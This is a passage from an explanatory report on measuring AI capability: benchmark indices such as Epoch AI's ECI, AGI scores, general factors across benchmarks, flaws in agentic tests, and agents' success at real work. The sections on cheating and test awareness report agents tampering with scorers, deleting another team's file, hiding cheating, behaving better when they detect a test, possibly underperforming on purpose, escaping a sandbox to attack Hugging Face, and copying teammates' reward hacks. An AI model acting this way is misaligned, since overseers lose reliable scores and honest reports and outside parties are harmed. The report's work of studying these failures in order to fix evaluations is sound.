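Claude 2.0: σ(1 × (1.40 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.40)) = 80%

Two years of progress separate these models, but WinoGrande is so easy for both that their scores differ by only 13 points. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, they would score 65% and 1%.

Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale of its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so ratios between ECI scores are meaningless. For example, GPT-5's score is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the published scale and 46% higher on the scale in the paper. By June 2026, the index drew on 41 benchmarks. A model's score can change slightly even if it isn't retested, because each new result changes the joint fit.

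The method's makers acknowledge some weaknesses. It uses each benchmark's overall score instead of the results on individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. It probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

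### How much one ECI value leaves open

Epoch AI publishes curves for converting an ECI value back into expected benchmark scores. It also publishes the actual results, which show how far models with the same ECI can differ. The four models below came out between January and May 2025. Their scores are on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition.

| Model | ECI | Score on OTIS Mock AIME |
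|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 136.2 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended thinking | 136.3 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 136.4 | 51% |

From the ECI alone, a reader would expect nearly the same score from all four, but the highest is more than twice the lowest. Scores on this benchmark rise steeply in that part of the scale, which makes it an unfavourable case. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explains 81% of the variation on average.

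Some of the remaining errors differ by company. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models also do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things.

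### Averages with fixed weights

A simpler index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, with the weights set in advance. The company Artificial Analysis runs each model on the same benchmarks under the same conditions and combines the scores in its Intelligence Index. A reader can recompute such an average by hand, and one model's score does not depend on which other models were tested. But every model has to take every test, and when the tests become too easy, the company has to replace them. Scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

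The same approach can apply to abilities instead of benchmarks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and give each a maximum of 10 points. A system that scores 100 is an AGI by this definition.

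| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, although three of the ten abilities did not improve. GPT-5 still scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

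Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the abilities are not equally essential. Under equal weights, scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage adds 9 points to the total, the same as scoring 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds thinks a system that cannot retain anything new lacks something general intelligence requires, but a slow system may not.

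### How strengths cancel weaknesses

In any average, a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one system scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two abilities, and another scores 0.6 on both. Both systems have a mean of 0.6, but other ways of combining the scores can give them different results.

| Method | Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 | Scores of 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
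| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean (2 divided by the sum of the reciprocals) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The right method depends on which abilities a task needs. If a task needs only the first ability, the uneven system succeeds 90% of the time and the even one 60%. If a task needs both abilities in turn, and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the other, the uneven system succeeds 27% of the time and the even one 36%. Many agent tasks are of this second kind, since an agent that writes excellent code still fails if it cannot find the right file.

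The ECI has the same problem, despite its more elaborate statistics. If two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the capability that best fits a system scoring 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other is the one that predicts 0.6 on each. The same capability best fits a system that scores 0.6 on both, so the two systems get the same ECI.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter version of the AGI score. It uses a family of means that includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and averages the results over the whole range between the arithmetic and the harmonic. GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the table.)

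The strict score is also partly arbitrary. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a floor of 1%, it would be about 39%, although the difference between knowing nothing and knowing 1% hardly matters to a user. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because a percentage on one benchmark and a percentage of human-level ability are not measured in the same unit.

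### Do benchmark scores move together?

This would matter little if abilities always rose and fell together, because uneven systems would then be rare. Psychologists have studied the same question in humans since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, affects performance on all the tests.

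Researchers now look for such a factor in benchmark results. Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations among many scores with a few unobserved variables. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. To decide how many factors or components to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random data of the same size and keeps only those larger than chance would produce.

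An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) by Burnell, Hao and colleagues, covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor, which explained about 66% of the variation. Maimon and colleagues later found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using a looser rule for how many factors to keep. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices.

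Most newer analyses find one dominant factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for it in the data behind the ECI. Three papers from spring 2026 used other collections of results: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In August 2026, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* analysed scores from Artificial Analysis, counting each model separately at each reasoning setting. Of these configurations, 96 had results on all 12 benchmarks.

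| Analysis | Data | Method | Share of variation in the largest factor | Further factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least 8 scores | Principal components | About half | One, borderline |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% | None |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | The WILD dataset | Principal components | Almost 70% | Up to two |
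| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% | None |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 74.5% of shared variation | None |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Zhu's figure excludes variation specific to a single benchmark, and it comes from a three-factor version of the analysis, although parallel analysis supported only one factor. Krakauer's figure is high partly because it is based on five benchmarks and on models of very different strength. But in every case, a model's score on one benchmark is quite informative about its scores on the rest. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

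Epoch AI's borderline second component is the most informative about agents. Strong results on The Agent Company, which simulates office work, two tests of operating a computer, and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio raise a model's score on it most. Strong results on video questions, visual physics and the hardest level of FrontierMath lower it. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". A single index would mix the Claude models' strength in agentic tasks with their weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The evidence for this component is thin, because it barely passes the test against random data and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores with estimates from similar models.

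### Why one strong factor does not prove one ability

Suppose researchers test three old models and three new ones on coding and mathematics.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 10 | 12 |
| Old B | 11 | 11 |
| Old C | 12 | 10 |
| New A | 90 | 92 |
| New B | 91 | 91 |
| New C | 92 | 90 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two subjects is 0.999. Within each generation it is −1, because models that are better at coding are worse at mathematics. The researchers would find an almost perfect general factor, but it would not help a customer choose among the three new models.

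Real benchmark data have a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate more strongly, and that benchmarks may rank models released close together differently.

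Researchers can check how much of the common factor comes from general progress by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar correction, and the largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was so small that the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. Parallel analysis still supported one factor in both studies. Models that outperform their contemporaries on one benchmark therefore tend to outperform them on others, though less consistently than the uncorrected figures suggest.

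Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies specialising in different abilities. That is plausible, but each period contains only seven models. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by 2024, and when most models score near the maximum, small accidental differences make up more of the remaining variation.

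A factor that survives these checks could still have several causes, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for separate work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence for it.

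The distinction matters most for forecasting. In a deep world, a rising index would be a good reason to expect progress on tasks that nobody has trained models to do. In a contingent world, the index could keep rising as long as developers kept funding work on each benchmarked skill, even if other skills did not improve.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Researchers tend to build tests of what current models can partly do, and the ECI's collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own strong factor as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Abilities outside the usual tests need not rise with the others. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0 for long-term memory storage, while the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10.

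Psychologists have debated for a century whether g, the general factor in people's test scores, is a mental capacity that causes those scores. Some accept g as a statistical summary of the scores but deny that such a capacity exists. A single index of AI capability requires only the statistical summary.

### How well does one number predict the rest?

A summary should let people predict results they have not seen. Zhu tested this by removing one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The main targets were four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use by agents. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on these four, and using three factors instead of one average explained 81%. Predictions based only on a model's release date and size explained 46%.

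The gain from the extra factors was small but larger than chance would explain, and it also appeared on most of the other benchmarks. But it appeared with linear methods, which made the best predictions, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu also left the other three work-related benchmarks in the data when predicting the fourth, which is easier than predicting performance on a kind of work that none of the benchmarks covers.

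Ho and colleagues checked their index against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation. For the 18 of 38 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. Some of the agreement between the index and the horizons may simply reflect that both rise over time. But scores on the individual benchmarks also rise over time, and most of those benchmarks predicted the horizons less well than the index did.

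### Do the units of an index mean anything?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, like Celsius. Gregory Lewis, who wrote about measures of AI progress as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that no current measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has meaningful units.

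Lewis's argument depends on how closely a test score tracks the property being tested, and how closely that property tracks what people care about. If both relationships are weak, a higher score is still some evidence of greater ability, but the size of the difference may mean nothing. Somebody who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets four, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

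The size of each step on the ECI depends on its logistic curve, under which a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and a rise from 73% to 88% are equal gains in capability. An S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution could fit the scores about as well, but would make the second gain nearly a tenth smaller than the first. Lewis concedes that swapping one reasonable curve for another would not change the overall picture much.

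A more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, a statistician can rank the models but cannot tell how far apart they are. The Rasch model, from measurement theory, is a partial remedy. It requires all test items to have the same slope, so a given gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, explains that researchers can test whether AI results meet the conditions for such a scale. The ECI does not meet them, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Lewis adds that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and that this ability need not rise in step with how useful or dangerous the models are.

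Benchmark designers also respond to the models they test. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year. Lewis suggests that some of this apparent acceleration, which most people would credit to the reasoning models that appeared later that year, could come from a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time, and they measured exactly what the new models were good at. Their slopes in the ECI are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive.

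The same progress can also look steady or accelerating depending on the axis. The ECI of leading models rises in roughly a straight line, while their time horizons grow exponentially. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis thinks the two charts are essentially the same except for how the vertical axis is stretched, and that the true pace cannot be determined from the data.

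Defenders of the index can answer that it does not need meaningful units to predict scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means, but note that many uses of their method do not require knowing this. If someone gave every capability a new number and adjusted the curves to match, the predicted benchmark scores would stay the same. A customer can use the index to predict which of two models will probably do better on a new test, and a researcher can use it to estimate a missing score, without assuming that each point is an equal step in capability.

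This defence works for rankings and predicted scores, but not for claims about the pace of progress. A claim that progress doubled in speed depends on distances along the scale, and so on the units that Lewis questions. It also requires a reliable way to tell a real change from noise, and Ho and colleagues' method is not yet reliable enough. When they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The difference matters to AI companies that use their own versions of the ECI for thresholds, because the order of the models is enough for a rule that applies when a model outranks a named predecessor, but not for one that applies when progress speeds up.

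## What must a test of AI agents get right before its score can be trusted?

METR and Epoch AI both calculate their numbers from test results, and better statistics cannot correct those results if they are wrong. For example, on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had a success rate of 35%, but an agent that did nothing would have scored 38%.

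### Tasks that need the ability, and scorers that recognise success

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent can pass some airline tasks with an empty response. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the scorer checks that it left the booking database unchanged. An empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so the agent passes without applying any of the airline's rules.

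A sound test needs both task validity and outcome validity. A task is valid if an agent can complete it when, and only when, it has the ability being tested. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this can fail with an exam on which a scholar and an answer key would both score 100%. Outcome validity requires the scorer to record a success if, and only if, the agent succeeded.

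Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report their results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found task validity problems in seven, outcome validity problems in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. They then ran experiments to estimate the size of the errors. The table also includes CVE-Bench, which they used to show how the checklist can improve a benchmark.

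| Benchmark | Type of work | Flaw | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents are not fully isolated from the tests that grade them | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | Up to 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | The scorer accepted some attacks that had not worked | About 33 points too high, since corrected |
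| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | The tests try too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | The scorer ignores irrelevant additions to an answer, and nobody had checked its AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Operating a web browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

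In the last column, the figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench are what an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw, so the score of an agent that didn't exploit it might be nearly right. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from work that AI systems actually produced, so they are better evidence that published scores were wrong.

Even small grading errors can change a ranking when the top scores are close. Earlier research found that 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that an agent could pass with an incorrect fix. According to Zhu and colleagues, such errors made 24% of the top 50 positions on the benchmark's leaderboard incorrect.

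Developers can find many of these flaws with little effort. They can run an agent that does nothing and see whether it passes. They can also look for odd patterns in a pilot run. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be broken, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, agents succeeded at one type of attack suspiciously often because of a bug, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

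A high average on the checklist doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is sound. Zhu and colleagues give a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies and average the points within each part, but a single failure can make all the other precautions worthless, as SWE-Lancer's does.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

People usually attribute a score to the model, but it also depends on the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them, and the scaffold then carries out the best one. Sceptics suspected that these scaffolds held models back, because companies have put far more work into their own coding products.

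METR (2026) tested this suspicion in a February note by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then comparing their time horizons with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also gave Claude Code four times the original budget of 8 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and the horizon barely changed.

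The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for a user who checks in now and then, and METR's tasks have no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also thinks that small changes to its versions of the products could have moderately improved their results.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with 21,730 agent runs using nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. The scaffold mattered a great deal here. On a benchmark of web tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct, so a company's position could depend on which scaffold the evaluator chose. Scaffolds built for one benchmark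 also usually beat a general-purpose one with the same model, in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on a test of fixing software bugs.

The two studies are compatible. METR compared scaffolds that give a model similar tools for similar work, whereas some of Kapoor and colleagues' scaffolds differ in what the model can see or were written for a particular test. METR's finding is therefore reassuring about time horizons on software tasks but provides little evidence about web agents.

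Agents with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in cost. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to run on the web benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Spending more doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, giving a model more reasoning effort left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this. If an agent has probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

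1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would pass 76% of tasks if the evaluator counted the best of four attempts, but under 1% if all four had to succeed. The gap is smaller in practice because an agent's repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. An agent that always solved 30% of the tasks and never solved the others would score 30% however the attempts were counted. The single-attempt score is the relevant one for someone who wants to give the agent a job once, without checking the result.

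### Whether the agent did the task or cheated

An agent can also pass a test by breaking the test's rules. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results.

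| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be due to chance. The rate also combines different kinds of misconduct. Some agents tampered with a scorer, while one that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was harmful, but it does not inflate a benchmark score as tampering with a scorer does.

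Subtracting Gray Swan's rates from an existing index would not correct it, because the rates come from different tasks. Evaluators have to find the cheating in their own runs and decide how to count it. METR (2026) reported in June that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with ReAct.

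Whether a test counts passes obtained by cheating can reverse a ranking. If agent A passes 60 of 100 runs but cheats in 25 of those passes, and agent B passes 45 without cheating, A leads 60 to 45 when all passes count, but B leads 45 to 35 when only honest ones do.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 60% | 45% | A |
| Leave them out | 47% (35 of 75) | 45% | A |
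| Count them as failures | 35% | 45% | B |

Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the agent's capability if the agent could have solved the task honestly. But if it cheated because the task was too hard, leaving the run out removes a failure from its record. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities should probably look at the range between the last two rows instead of choosing one.

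Cheating is common enough in real tests to distort their scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, and cheating had inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. Explicitly telling models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but instructions made four models cheat more.

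Other audits found much less cheating. NIST reviewed logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and found that GPT-5 had used an online solution to solve three tasks, o3 had done so on one, and the other models on none. Those models were older, which may explain part of the gap. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had checked had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A cheating rate therefore depends on the model, the tasks, the instructions and the auditor.

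Auditors cannot rely on models to admit cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models would not admit it, and the Institute found that reading the models' written reasoning did not expose every case either. The Institute has people review the runs behind its published results. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found that one scaffold had been giving agents examples from the benchmark itself, and they had to discard that scaffold's results after paying for the runs.

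### Whether the agent behaves the same way outside the test

An agent may refrain from cheating on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems typically know when they are being tested, and they can and do choose to behave better when they are. This is mainly a problem for tests of what an agent tends to do, such as whether it respects limits on its permissions. It affects capability scores less, because an agent that behaves well and tries hard still shows what it can do. But METR also warns that capable models may deliberately underperform on some evaluations, which would make their capability scores too low.

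METR is considering several remedies. Evaluators could build simulations realistic enough to pass for real work, though METR doubts whether this is feasible. They could check a model's internal activity or written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. Companies could also track and investigate bad behaviour in real use.

GPT-5's offers of help to an absent user suggest that models do not always recognise a test. A test can also affect real systems outside it. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents attempting a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

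An agent's surroundings can change its behaviour even if it never considers whether it is being tested. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Evaluators usually test agents one at a time, so a company that runs them in teams could see far more cheating than the published rates suggest.

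### Which people the agent is compared with

Many scores are implicitly comparisons with people, and "human level" means little until the evaluator describes those people. Readers need to know how skilled they were, whether they knew the material, what tools and pay they received, and how the results of those who failed were handled. These details can change a result greatly. For example, METR's own engineers worked much faster than its contractors.

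Some benchmarks have no human comparison group. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science. Its developers assessed it against Zhu and colleagues' checklist and took many of the recommended precautions, such as keeping final test data away from the agent and having a separate agent do the scoring. They name the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main gap. Their results can show that an agent beat a published method, but a human researcher with the same time and computing power might have beaten that method too.

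### Matching the evidence to the claim

How much of this evidence evaluators need depends on the claim they want to make. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) starts with the claim and works back to the evidence. To support a broad claim, such as that a model can reason, evaluators have to show that the tasks cover the ability, that the scores agree with other measures of it, and that the result holds in other settings.

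Many benchmark developers skip this work. Only about half of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity. Even that share probably overstates the benchmarks' quality, because the reviewers recorded what the articles contained and did not try to break the benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues did try, and they found serious flaws in some of the most widely used ones.

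The developer of the coding agent that passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks could claim that the agent can do those tasks, or that it can work unsupervised.

| Evidence | "Can do this task set" | "Can work unsupervised" |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each task requires the ability and is possible to score correctly | The tasks resemble the jobs the agent will receive, including unclear and impossible ones |
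| Set-up | The developer states the scaffold, budget and number of attempts | The agent has the scaffold and permissions it will have at work, and one attempt per job |
| Cheating | Reviewers searched the passing runs and explain how they counted cheating | The agent rarely cheats, even among other agents that do |
| Failures | Their number | Their number, their consequences, and whether the agent reports them |
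| Behaviour | The agent did not hold back | The agent behaves as well when it sees no sign of a test |
| People | Needed only for a comparison with people | How often unsupervised employees make equally serious mistakes |

A careful developer could collect everything in the middle column within the benchmark, but the right-hand column requires different tests. Lassiter and Bent point out that the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard measure specific abilities, such as solving programming problems, rather than the components of being an agent, such as autonomy. Kapoor and colleagues add that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

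Serious failures are also rare, so a test needs many runs to estimate how often they happen. If an agent completes n independent runs without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean runs would show only that the rate is below about 1%, and an agent that does 100 jobs a day could still cause about one serious failure a day. If the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, they would show less, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

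Even thousands of clean test runs would not show how the agent behaves in real work if it could tell that it was being tested. Before giving the agent more autonomy, the company would still need records from real work, which it could collect while employees review what the agent does.

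## Do the scores predict what agents do in real work?

In the records that METR and several AI companies have begun to publish, agents have so far succeeded at real work much less often than a straightforward reading of their test scores suggests. Most of these records cover programming and AI research, the same fields as the main tests, so the scores ought to predict performance fairly well. Part of the gap may come from how evaluators count human working hours.

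### Passing the tests and passing review

The simplest check is to have people review work that a benchmark has already scored. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as a success if it passes automated tests. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for three of the benchmark's projects. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers also reject some human-written fixes, so METR had them review some of those and adjusted for how often they rejected them. The maintainers would still not have accepted roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

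Many of the rejected fixes had not solved the original problem, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, so the maintainers were objecting to more than style. Some of the fixes were badly written or broke other code.

METR does not present this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can read the reviewer's comments and try again. The agents were also released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

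Rejections like these can shorten a time horizon far more than they lower a success rate. For example, suppose an agent has a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7, and maintainers reject a quarter of its passes at every task length. Its horizon would fall to about an hour and a half, because it would have to pass the tests two thirds of the time to get half of its work accepted. If they rejected half of its passes, it would have no 50% horizon, because it would need a perfect test score to get half of its work accepted.

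### What OpenAI's researchers get from their agents

OpenAI has published two studies of how its own research staff use coding agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the basic method. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which would inflate the success rate if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

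The November study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the method and reported how often agents finished without human help. The success rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The horizons are rough estimates from METR's formula, assuming that all tasks in a group have the same length (2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of each group's lower and upper limits).

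| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's latest tests. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is less reliable because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table.

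OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents are not the only possible reason for the rise. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers split their requests evenly between these two kinds of work, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they moved to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the same agents would succeed 68% of the time. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the agents' improvement, because OpenAI's September study found researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks.

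METR had a similar problem in a randomised trial with software developers. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the trial probably understated AI's benefit.

One remedy is to give everyone the same task, as METR did in its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Differences in what people chose to delegate can't explain that gap. But the result comes from one task with an easily checked outcome, and it measures people working with AI, so it cannot replace OpenAI's figures for agents working alone.

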